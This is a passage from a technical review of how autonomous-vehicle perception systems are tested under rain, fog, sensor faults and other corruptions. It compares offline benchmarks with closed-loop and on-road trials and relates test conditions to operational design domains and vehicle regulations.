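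Xia and colleagues then measured rainfall at a third facility, on its "drizzle" setting, at 45 points within an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. The averages along five parallel lines down the lane ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres an hour, so a car could receive more than twice as much rain after moving less than a lane's width to one side. On four of the five lines, the drizzle was heavier than the heaviest simulated lidar rain in nuScenes-C.

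The artificial rain also had the wrong mix of drops. In natural rain, bigger drops fall faster, but the artificial rain contained many small, slow ones. Xia and colleagues compared its drop sizes and speeds with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two best paths scored 0.43 and 0.46. They also compared lidar returns from a dummy 20 metres away with returns from an identical setup in natural rain. The lidar comparison is more relevant to a perception test, because rain with unrealistic drops may still affect lidar realistically.

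Changes in the drops of simulated rain can even reverse a result. Xia and colleagues describe a chamber experiment in which the number of lidar points returned from a target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a different nozzle arrangement, which changed the drops and the spray pattern. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) reduces the risk of such misreadings by recording rain intensity, drop sizes, wind and visibility alongside the camera, lidar and radar data. Its targets stand 10 to 112 metres away. Recordings of this kind are well suited to checking a simulator's physics one sensor at a time, but they can't replace street scenes for ranking detectors, because a test hall contains so few objects.

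### Generated weather

Newer systems use generative models to redraw a clear driving video as a rainy or snowy one. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained such a system on 7,000 bad-weather and 1,000 clear videos. The system adds wet-road reflections, splashes from tyres and drops on the windscreen, which older simulators mostly omit. A vision-language model compared the results with real footage and rated their realism 4.99 out of 5 on average.

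Like the classifiers of Gao and colleagues, that score is evidence only of likeness. The bigger worry is that editing can make the labels wrong. If the generator moves a pedestrian or paints out a lane marking, the original labels no longer match the image, and a detector that reports the edited scene correctly loses points. Ning and colleagues measured how far the outlines of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians overlapped before and after editing. The average overlap was 0.54, and it rose to 0.69 after they trained the generator to preserve the outlines. They note that bad weather also makes these outlines harder to detect, so some of the remaining mismatch may be harmless. But KITTI requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars, so a perfect detector could lose many points if edits shift objects this much.

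A convincing test would use a route recorded in both clear weather and real rain, add generated rain to the clear recording, and run a dozen or more detectors on both the real and the generated rain. The real footage would also have to be absent from the generator's training data. *AutoAWG* (2026), for example, trained its weather generator partly on a few thousand ACDC images, so those images can't serve as an independent check.

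## Tests on a moving vehicle and in closed-loop simulation

A recording fixes the car's route. If a detector misses a parked van in one frame, the next frame still comes from the path the original driver took around it. In a closed-loop test the system drives, so missing the van can change the car's path and what the sensors record afterwards. These changes make some errors grow and others disappear.

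### How driving changes the size of an error

A car travelling at 20 km/h and pointing 1 degree to the right of its intended path drifts about 10 centimetres a second, so without a correction it is a metre off course after ten seconds. An offline test would show only a steady error of 1 degree. A driving system normally corrects the drift, but a network trained mostly on images from the middle of the lane may steer worse the further it strays. Errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out, even if their average size is the same.

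*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two steering networks with similar offline errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trials. The first network's predictions included one large mistake in a bend, which is hard to spot in an average error.

Detection errors usually pass through a tracker, which links the boxes from one frame to the next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), the simulated car's planner receives an object only after the tracker has followed it for four consecutive frames. A detector that finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames, independently each time, needs 5.2 frames on average to get four in a row, which is about a quarter of a second at 20 frames a second. At 50%, it needs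 30 frames on average, or 1.5 seconds, so reducing recall by less than half makes the delay almost six times as long.

Other perception errors do not change how the vehicle drives. A tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses in one frame, and a planner can ignore a misplaced bounding box on a road the vehicle will not use. In junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, scaling all perceived distances by the same wrong factor did not significantly increase collisions, even though the error could be as large as the distance itself.

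### From recordings to a real street

Several steps lie between testing on a recording and testing on a public road. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the vehicle's own computers, which shows whether it is fast enough. "Vehicle-in-the-loop" has two meanings. In *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2024), it means a real car connected to a simulator, which supplies camera, lidar and radar data and updates the scene as the car steers and brakes. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes how the University of Tennessee does this with the car on a steerable dynamometer, a rig that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) uses the term for a car that drives down a real street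 while software alters its sensor data.

| Test | Scene | Vehicle | Do errors affect later inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Recorded | None | No |
| Hardware-in-the-loop, by replay | Recorded | The car's computers only | No |
| Closed-loop simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Car connected to a simulator | Simulated | Real | Yes |
| Altered sensor data on a street | Real | Real | Yes |

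A simulated failure may not occur on a real car. On a real car running Apollo, Tian and colleagues reproduced more than 60% of the safety violations they had found in simulation.

### Seventy-two perturbations in a Volkswagen

Lambertenghi and colleagues used 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations, most of them from existing corruption toolkits such as *MultiCorrupt* and the one by Dong and colleagues. They applied the camera perturbations at five severity levels and the lidar perturbations at three, giving 298 combinations. They ran all 298 offline on a 128-second recording and again on the car's computers. They then made 119 runs with a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h, and 30 more to test a retrained model, bringing the total across all stages to 745 executions.

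All the driving took place on one 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars partly blocking the lane, and no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. The group reports more than 48 hours of real-world driving, but 149 runs of that length at 20 km/h take less than three and a half hours, so most of the 48 hours must have been spent on something else.

The car had two driving systems. One was a small neural network, trained on 150 drives along the same street, that turned a camera image directly into a steering angle. The other was a lidar pipeline that removed the ground points, grouped the remaining points into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and planned a path around the boxes. Neither contained a trained 3D detector like those on the nuScenes leaderboard, and the steering network produced no object list. We can therefore infer little from the results about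 how a car using BEVFusion, for example, would drive.

In offline tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how much each perturbation changed the steering angle, using mean squared error, and what share of its original detections the lidar pipeline still made. On the street, they started each perturbation at its highest level, moved down a level after each failure and stopped at the first success.

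| Perturbation | Offline effect, averaged over levels | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Error of 0.10 | Level 4 finished, level 5 collided |
| Camera: glass blur | Error of 0.23 | Level 2 finished, levels 3 to 5 oversteered |
| Camera: raindrops | Error of 0.80 | Level 5 finished |
| Camera: snowflakes | Error of 2.66 | Level 1 finished, levels 2 to 5 steered too erratically to start |
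| Lidar: point loss, Dong and colleagues | 97% of detections kept | Level 1 finished, levels 2 and 3 collided |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% kept | Levels 1 and 3 collided, level 2 understeered |
| Lidar: missing beams | 75% kept | Level 1 finished, levels 2 and 3 collided |
| Lidar: point loss, *MultiCorrupt* | 74% kept | Level 3 finished |
| Lidar: narrowed field of view | 38% kept | Level 1 finished, levels 2 and 3 collided |

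The steering errors of 0.10 and 0.80 correspond to roughly 18 and 51 degrees at the steering wheel if the unit is radians, as the rest of the results imply. The high-pass filter, which leaves only fine detail in the image, has the smaller error, but it led to a collision after 96% of the route. With simulated raindrops on the lens, the car finished the route at the highest level.

Driving failed at every level of impulse noise, which displaces a few lidar points by a large distance, although the pipeline kept 96% of its detections. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detected vehicles vanish and reappear between frames during the drives and suggest that this flicker disrupted the planner. Their offline measure may also have missed false detections, because it counts only the original boxes that disappear. If stray points form a cluster and the pipeline draws a box around it, the car may swerve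 to avoid an object that isn't there while the retention rate stays at 100%.

### How much one run can show

The group seems to have driven each combination of perturbation and level only once, since the outcomes in its results table add up to about 120 and it reports 119 runs. When *MultiCorrupt*'s point loss "succeeded at all levels", the car therefore finished one run at the highest level and did not drive at the other two.

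Chance probably decided some of these outcomes. The car finished when *MultiCorrupt*'s point loss removed a quarter of the detections, but collided twice when the milder version from Dong and colleagues removed 3%. It is hard to see why losing fewer points would be more dangerous. The high-pass filter has almost the same offline error at every level, and the car finished at level 4 and nearly finished at level 5, so it might have finished level 5 in a repeat run.

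Repeated runs on unaltered data would show how often each system fails without perturbations. The steering network finished all three such runs in the later retraining test. No similar series exists for the lidar pipeline, which failed about 36 of its 50 perturbed runs. If it also hit a parked car in one of every five normal drives, the perturbations would not be the cause of several of those failures.

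Across all the tested settings, failure on the street had a rank correlation of 0.56 with offline steering error and 0.40 with loss of lidar detections. Both correlations are moderate, and some of the scatter must come from running each setting only once. Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five camera settings with the largest offline errors with the five that had the highest failure rates, and found no overlap. That comparison means little, because a single run gives a failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and about three dozen camera settings tie for the highest rate.

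The group treats distance from the normal path as a sign that a perturbation impaired driving even when the run finished. The camera network strayed furthest under glass blur, by 1.29 metres on average. But the same network strayed 1.18 metres on average without any perturbation in the retraining test, which used a slightly longer route, so most of the perturbed runs look normal by this measure.

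Despite these problems, the study is strong evidence that low offline error does not guarantee safe driving, because glass blur and impulse noise each caused three failures in a row. It is weaker evidence about which perturbations are most dangerous.

### What a perturbation can do in 33 milliseconds

On a moving car, the software has to alter each image or scan before the next one arrives. The Passat's camera delivers 30 images a second and its lidar 5 scans a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a scan. Lambertenghi and colleagues timed every perturbation on the car's hardware and excluded 5 of the 41 camera perturbations and 11 of the 31 lidar ones. The excluded camera perturbations include fog, which takes 288 milliseconds per image, and rain, which takes 40.

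The slowest was *MultiCorrupt*'s lidar snow, which took about 36 seconds per scan. At 20 km/h, the car would have driven 200 metres before the first snowy scan was ready. None of the physically simulated lidar snow, rain or fog was fast enough. The text lists one of the three snow models as usable, but its average time in the table is 874 milliseconds. The snow can't be precomputed either, because the car's future positions aren't known.

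The group therefore wrote cheaper versions of snow, rain and fog that take less than 2 milliseconds. A point at distance *d* survives with this probability:

P(*d*) = exp(−α*d*)

The program deletes some lidar points and adds false ones near the sensor. The constant α sets the severity. With α at 0.03 per metre, a point 30 metres away has a 41% chance of surviving, so if a car at that distance has 100 lidar points, about 41 remain, scattered over its surface.

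In the fog simulator of Hahner and colleagues, by contrast, points at the same distance turn into fog points at nearly the same fog density, so such a car would keep or lose almost all its points. A clustering algorithm may handle a thinned-out car well but fail completely on a missing one. The simpler version's α also no longer corresponds to a visibility in metres, because it is a rate of deletion and not a physical attenuation of light.

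| Lidar weather | Physical models, detections kept | Cheap version, detections kept |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 35%, 43%, 96% | 89% |
| Fog | 88%, 95% | 77% |
| Rain | 96% | 91% |

The fast approximation of snow is far milder than two of the three physical models, while the fast approximations of fog and rain are harsher than their physical models. The car failed at every level of the approximated fog, but it never drove through the fog of nuScenes-C, so this doesn't show that it would fail there. A closed-loop simulator doesn't need these approximations because it can stop its clock for the 36 seconds the program takes to compute each scan.

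### Real mud, raindrops and glare

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether training on simulated perturbations helps in bad real-world conditions. They made one perturbed copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and its level at random, and fine-tuned the steering network on both the original and perturbed images. They then drove the original and fine-tuned networks along the full street three times in each of five conditions.

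| Condition | Original network, runs finished | Fine-tuned network, runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Outside normal conditions, the fine-tuned network finished 12 of 12 runs and the original finished 1 of 12, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But 12 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, so the result shows a big improvement but does not establish that the car is safe in mud.

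The cause of the improvement is less clear. The fine-tuned network was trained on about twice as many images as the other network, and no control network received the same amount of extra training on clean images. The fine-tuned network also drove slightly closer to the normal path in normal conditions, an average of 1.02 metres away against 1.18, which extra training alone might explain. Both networks had learned to drive on the test street, although in a different season.

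The raindrop results show that a network can pass a simulated test and still fail in real conditions. The original network finished its run with simulated raindrops at the highest level. With real raindrops, on a somewhat longer stretch of the same street, it failed all three times, after 35% to 61% of the route. The same simulated perturbations still seem to have been useful for training, which agrees with the lidar snow results in the previous section.

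### Recognising a stop sign in time

Some driving tests can be run without a self-driving car. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, propose a criterion based on stopping distance. The criterion is whether the software recognises a stop sign while the car can still stop in front of it.

The stopping distance in metres is the distance covered before braking begins plus the distance covered while braking:

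stopping distance = (*s* × *r*) / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. Dividing by 3.6 converts km/h to metres per second, and the 250 combines that conversion with gravity. At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) with a 1-second reaction time, the car covers 13.4 metres before it brakes. Braking takes another 12.4 metres on dry asphalt (friction 0.75), for a total of 25.84 metres, and 37.3 metres on wet asphalt (friction 0.25), for a total of 50.72 metres.

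The group then runs five image detectors, all trained on everyday photographs, to find the sign, and averages their confidence scores. The average must reach 0.75 before the car comes within the stopping distance, and must not drop below 0.75 after that. The second condition matters because a planner might release the brakes if the sign seems to disappear.

The group ran 972 scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying cloud, rain, fog, sun position and occlusion, and 1,056 more with harsher settings. Fog, low sun and night reduced performance the most. The confidence of YOLOv8, one of the five detectors, fell steadily as fog rose from 0% to 67% on the simulator's scale, and an object in front of the sign delayed recognition further.

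In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign. Average confidence is close to zero at the stopping distance and passes 0.75 only within 13.55 metres of the sign. A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres during its one-second reaction time, so it would start braking as it reached the sign and stop about 12 metres beyond it. At night in rain, with the same ambulance, confidence rises to 0.68, then falls to 0.55 as the car gets closer, before passing 0.75.

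Vassilev and colleagues also filmed two approaches with a real car and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, confidence was high from 28 metres away, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres. At 25 mph, the stopping distance is 19.8 metres. None of the five detectors had found the sign by that point, and their average confidence passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

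The criterion is an advance on average precision because it turns speed and road conditions into a pass-or-fail requirement for the detector. However, the group weakened the test by applying the dry-road stopping distance, rounded to 25.55 metres in the experiments, to every simulated scenario, including those with heavy rain. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would pass, although the group calculated that the car needs 50.72 metres to stop.

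Averaging five detectors also makes the result hard to apply to any one car. If four of them output 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails, even for a car that uses one of the four that detected it. Neither part of the study is closed-loop. The simulated car kept a constant speed whatever the detectors found, and a human drove the real one. The criterion can therefore be added to an offline benchmark fairly easily, as long as the recordings show objects at known distances.

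### Whether offline scores predict driving scores

The best evidence for 3D detectors comes from Schreier and colleagues. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, to get 16 models. They ran each model with the same tracker and planner on 36 simulated routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and broken traffic rules.

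| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

These high correlations support using ordinary detection scores to compare detectors. The metrics in the last two rows measure how much a detector's errors alter the planner's output, which ought to matter more than the boxes themselves, yet they predicted driving less well. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, perhaps because the weighting favours cautious cars that finish less of the route.

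With 16 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS and from 0.51 to 0.93 for average precision, so the data don't establish that NDS correlates more strongly. Both correlations will probably be weaker on a real benchmark, for two reasons. Half of the models were only half trained, and such a wide range of quality makes models easier to rank. Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline scores from logs of the test drives, so each detector was scored on scenes from its own drives, whereas nuScenes-C uses scenes from other drives. None of the data contained corruptions, and all the models used the same planner.

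The choice of offline measure matters more for systems that plan a path directly from sensor data. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026) collected published scores for such systems. Among seven of them, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not predict the simulated driving score. (The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, but its table yields −0.14. Neither differs significantly from zero.) Among eight, a newer offline score, which checks whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays within the road edges and makes progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulated driving score.

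One of the eight, SafeDrive, had the best offline results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, because the test penalises cars that are too slow. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of one planner and found that those with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse. A likely reason is that recorded traffic can't react, so the offline test counts a collision where a real driver would have braked.

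A large offline error does not always lead to a failure when the network drives, so an offline test can reject a system that would complete its route. Simulated raindrops changed the Passat's steering command by up to 3.78 radians offline, more than half a turn of the wheel, but the car still finished the route. Earlier work on steering networks had found a closer link. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that offline tests are too optimistic because they don't let errors accumulate, but that every large offline error also led to a severe violation when the network drove. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) reached the same result.

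### Closed-loop tests with corrupted sensors

Few closed-loop studies corrupt the sensor data, and their results are noisy. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* tested driving networks on the same 36 routes that Schreier and colleagues used. TransFuser, an established camera-lidar network, scored 32.1 out of 100 with a corrupted camera, 36.4 with a corrupted lidar and 24.5 with both. It still completed 77% to 89% of the route on average. The low scores came mainly from collisions and broken traffic rules, so the car mostly kept driving when it should have slowed down or stopped.

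The paper's new network scored 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points, so any one of the three differences would have to be 14 or 15 points to be significant in a standard *t*-test. All three differences favor the new network, which is encouraging. But the comparison has no scores on clean data, so it doesn't show how much the corruptions reduced driving performance.

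Leaving out that baseline can be misleading. *S-RAF* (2024) added faults to the sensors of several simulated driving systems. One of them, LBC, appeared very robust because its score hardly changed, but it completed only 28% of each route on average, so its score had little room to fall. For the same reason, relative scores in offline tests overstate the robustness of weak detectors such as PointPillars.

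Simulation makes it practical to repeat a test enough times to estimate a failure rate, which a single run on a street can't provide. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes 150 simulated runs with each of 17 camera failures and 150 with none, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. With 150 runs, the margin of error on a failure rate is at most 8 percentage points.

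### When an offline test is the right tool

Offline tests are much faster. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute a detector's offline scores and three days to drive it through the simulated routes on one graphics card. At those rates, testing one model on all 135 conditions in nuScenes-C would take 9 hours offline and 405 days in closed loop. Offline tests also give every model exactly the same input, whereas in closed loop two cars that drive differently soon face different traffic.

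*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares offline tests of a network to unit tests of ordinary software, which check one component before anyone assembles the system. That role seems right for offline tests, which are well suited to checking whether a new version of a detector has become worse in fog, comparing detectors that differ clearly in quality, and running corruptions that are too slow or too dangerous for a moving car. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) regards offline scores as auxiliary indicators because they can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from a mistake.

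A claim that a car can drive safely with a given fault needs closed-loop evidence, with enough repeats to estimate a failure rate and an equal number of runs without the fault. Testers can use offline results to choose some of the conditions for these runs, but should pick others at random from those that look harmless offline. Impulse noise was not among the worst offline cases, so a team that drove only those cases would not have tested the Passat with it.

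## How test conditions compare with the conditions vehicles meet

An average over 27 corruptions is useful to a manufacturer only if those corruptions resemble the conditions its vehicles will meet. Snow scores matter little to a taxi service in Phoenix, and a test set without darkness omits a large part of any taxi's operating hours. Comparing test conditions with those a vehicle will meet starts with its operational design domain (ODD).

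### An ODD beside a list of corruptions

ISO 34503, the international standard for writing an operational design domain (ODD), sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, uses the same three headings and adds operational constraints. DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a French transport ministry document, takes the usual definition of an ODD from the engineering body SAE. That definition is open-ended and sets no level of detail. "City streets in light rain" would fit it, but is too vague to compare with a benchmark.

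An ODD with measured limits is easier to compare with test conditions. Suppose a vehicle may drive in a mapped district at up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and with visibility of at least 150 metres, but never in snow. All five levels of lidar rain in nuScenes-C are inside that ODD, though the heaviest is only 7.29 millimetres an hour. Three of the five fog levels are inside it, but the other two, with visibility of about 100 and 50 metres, are outside. The published fog score averages all five, so it includes conditions in which this vehicle must not drive.

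The EU rule lists seven ODD conditions that a vehicle has to recognise. The next table compares them with nuScenes-C.

| Condition in the EU rule | Counterpart in nuScenes-C | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | Rain and snow | Heavier rain for lidar, spray, lying snow |
| Fog and mist | Fog | A visibility in metres for the camera images |
| Light intensity | Strong sunlight | Darkness, headlight glare |
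| Time of day | None | Controlled day and night versions of a scene |
| Road and lane markings | None | Any score for markings |
| Road category | None | Separate results for each type of road |
| Geographical area | None | Anywhere but Boston and Singapore |

Only the four weather corruptions match an environmental condition in the ODD, and most of the other 23 have no counterpart in it. Noise, missing points and misalignment are mainly faults, which the EU rule treats separately as "failure scenarios". Motion blur and fast-moving objects relate to speed, which an ODD does limit. The object corruptions include shearing a car and adding noise only inside its bounding box, effects that few, if any, operating conditions would produce. Yet the eight object corruptions make up 30% of an unweighted average over all 27, while weather makes up 15%.

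The EU rule also requires the vehicle to notice when it is about to leave its ODD and to bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary. These benchmarks don't score that task. For the vehicle in the example, recognising that visibility has dropped below 150 metres matters more than finding cars when visibility is 50 metres.

### Three meanings of coverage

A claim that a test "covers the ODD" can mean at least three things. Condition coverage is the share of listed conditions that the test includes at all. Combination coverage is the share of possible combinations of those conditions that the test includes. Exposure coverage is the share of the vehicle's operating time spent in conditions like the tested ones.

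Coverage of conditions, combinations and operating time can differ widely for the same test. Suppose a vehicle meets rain, fog and low sun, each either present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Suppose also that it spends 85% of its time with none of them, 14% with exactly one and 1% with two or more. A test in clear weather alone covers none of the three conditions and one of the eight combinations, but 85% of operating time. Adding a separate test for each condition covers all three conditions and raises coverage of operating time to 99%, but still leaves out half the combinations. The untested 1% of operating time includes driving into low sun on a wet road.

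de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, address a related problem: whether the scenarios that engineers extract from driving data cover the relevant aspects of the ODD. A large database can still have gaps, because another thousand hours on the same sunny motorway add exposure but no new conditions.

Measuring exposure coverage requires weather records and the vehicle's timetable, because a robotaxi that works evenings drives in the dark more than a daytime shuttle in the same city. It also requires the strength of each condition, which benchmark averages don't account for. The nuScenes-C rain score gives drizzle of 0.2 millimetres an hour the same weight as rain of 7.29 millimetres an hour, although a vehicle will rarely encounter the two equally often.

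### How a desert changes the ranking

Changing the weight given to each weather condition can change which model ranks first. The next table uses Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C weather scores (mAP) for three fusion models. The desert weights are invented, with 80% strong sunlight, 10% rain, 10% fog and no snow.

| Model | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight | Equal weights | Desert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
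| TransFusion | 63.30 | 65.35 | 53.67 | 55.14 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| FUTR3D | 52.73 | 58.40 | 53.19 | 57.70 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| BEVFusion | 62.84 | 66.13 | 54.10 | 64.42 | 61.9 | 63.6 |

TransFusion leads FUTR3D by 3.9 points when all conditions are weighted equally, but trails it by 1.3 points in the desert. FUTR3D leads whenever there is strong sunlight more than 59% of the time, if rain and fog split the rest equally.

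But even a desert vehicle spends many hours in ordinary light, when the clean scores apply (66.38 for TransFusion and 64.17 for FUTR3D). If it spends half its time in ordinary light and the desert weights apply to the other half, TransFusion leads again, by 61.2 to 60.7. A buyer would therefore have to know how often the sun meets the benchmark's definition of "strong sunlight", which nuScenes-C bases on the size of the sun in pixels and the share of lidar points it disturbs. Such small gaps between the two models may also be noise between training runs.

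BEVFusion beats FUTR3D on clean data and in all four weather types, so it ranks higher however these conditions are weighted. Looking for such cases first makes sense because the models can be ranked without weather statistics.

### Why rare conditions need more weight

Weighting by time is a clear improvement on equal weights, but it can make the most dangerous conditions almost disappear. What matters for safety is the expected harm per hour, added up over the conditions *i*:

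expected harm = Σ *p*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

Here *p* is the share of time spent in a condition, *r* is the number of crashes per hour in it, and *h* is the average harm per crash. A time-weighted benchmark score uses only *p*.

Suppose a vehicle spends 99% of its time in clear air, where it has one serious crash per million hours, and 1% in dense fog, where it has 200 per million hours. Over a million hours, it will have about one serious crash in clear air and two in fog. A benchmark score weighted by driving time gives fog 1% of the weight, although two thirds of the serious crashes happen in fog. A new detector that did slightly better in clear air and much worse in fog could therefore score higher and cause more crashes.

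Hardly anyone knows *r* for each condition, since estimating it is the reason for testing. A manufacturer that guessed *r* could choose the weights that suit its detector. Setting a minimum requirement for each condition avoids this problem, because a good result in sunshine then can't compensate for a failure in fog.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Hoss and colleagues reviewed in 2021 what safety standards and the UN's lane-keeping regulation asked of perception tests.

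| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on faults in vehicle electronics | A specification of each function and tests against it | How to specify a learned detector completely |
| ISO/PAS 21448, on hazards that arise without a fault | A search for "triggering events", such as bad weather, that could cause dangerous behaviour | How to carry out the perception tests |
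| UL 4600, on autonomous products | A safety case that includes rates of missed and false objects | Which other metrics to add |
| UN Regulation 157, on motorway lane keeping | A minimum field of view and detection of conditions that reduce it | Exact test settings, which the testing body chooses |

ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022 and now covers the higher levels of automation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components in vehicles, including the quality and completeness of their data.

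UL 4600 is the easiest of these to connect to a public benchmark, since a benchmark can measure missed objects and false detections. But a vehicle's detector runs at a chosen confidence threshold, so the benchmark would have to report both error rates at a stated threshold instead of average precision.

The newest rules cover the whole driving system. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global ones on 24 June 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). These rules, UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, apply from SAE Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request.

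The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the central requirement as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than a single performance metric. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, similarly records that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

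Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 that require a manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors judge the combined results of simulation, track and road tests, and the evidence has to extend to conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven no longer count as evidence. That goes further than the quoted text, which includes real-world testing as one of its three pillars. A harder problem is that the quoted paragraphs attach no number to "reasonable", so two manufacturers could propose very different targets.

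A June 2026 proposal to amend the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A manufacturer that relied on simulated fog, for example, would have to disclose if its simulator made the fog equally dense everywhere.

The EU rule is more specific. It suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation and sets out traffic situations that a vehicle must handle. In one, a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle moves into the automated vehicle's lane. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, most vehicles must avoid the collision if it is more than 1.64 seconds (27 metres) away. This applies in all environmental conditions, as long as the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

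An engineer can turn that into a target for perception. The tracker in the simulation study by Schreier and colleagues confirms an object after four detections in a row. It runs at 20 frames a second, so 0.72 seconds allows 14 frames. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of finding the pedestrian in each frame, the tracker confirms the pedestrian in time in 99% of cases. If rain reduces that chance to 50%, the tracker confirms the pedestrian in time in only 35% of cases. A recall target at 27 metres in rain would be far more useful here than mAP over the whole scene.

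National rules differ in how they check such claims. China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems takes effect in July 2027 and requires third-party tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. In the United States, the global rules have no automatic force. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each signatory is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation, but can notify the forum that it is unable to. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

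None of these standards or rules requires a score on a public benchmark for approval. A score could still support a safety case, for instance as one of UL 4600's "other relevant metrics", if the manufacturer could argue that the test conditions match its ODD. Regulators have a reason to avoid a fixed public test. DGITM (2025) points out that a finite list of scenarios can conflict with the aim of covering as many situations as possible. The EU rule deals with this by combining a minimum list with a duty to generate further scenarios, whose settings shouldn't be limited to values already in databases.

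The UN rules may become more detailed. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* on the wiki Newly Possible, seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed in November 2026 to authorise a second phase of work on the rules.

### What road records can and cannot show

Road records should supply the missing weights, but they mostly count events without giving the hours or miles driven. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. In that study, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

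That is good evidence about the service as a whole but much weaker evidence about bad weather, since none of the four cities has regular snow and the headline rate isn't broken down by conditions. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles with two crashes per million miles, and 1% of those miles are in fog. If none of the crashes happened in fog, the true rate there could still be as high as 30 per million miles at 95% confidence (3 divided by 0.1 million), or 15 times the average.

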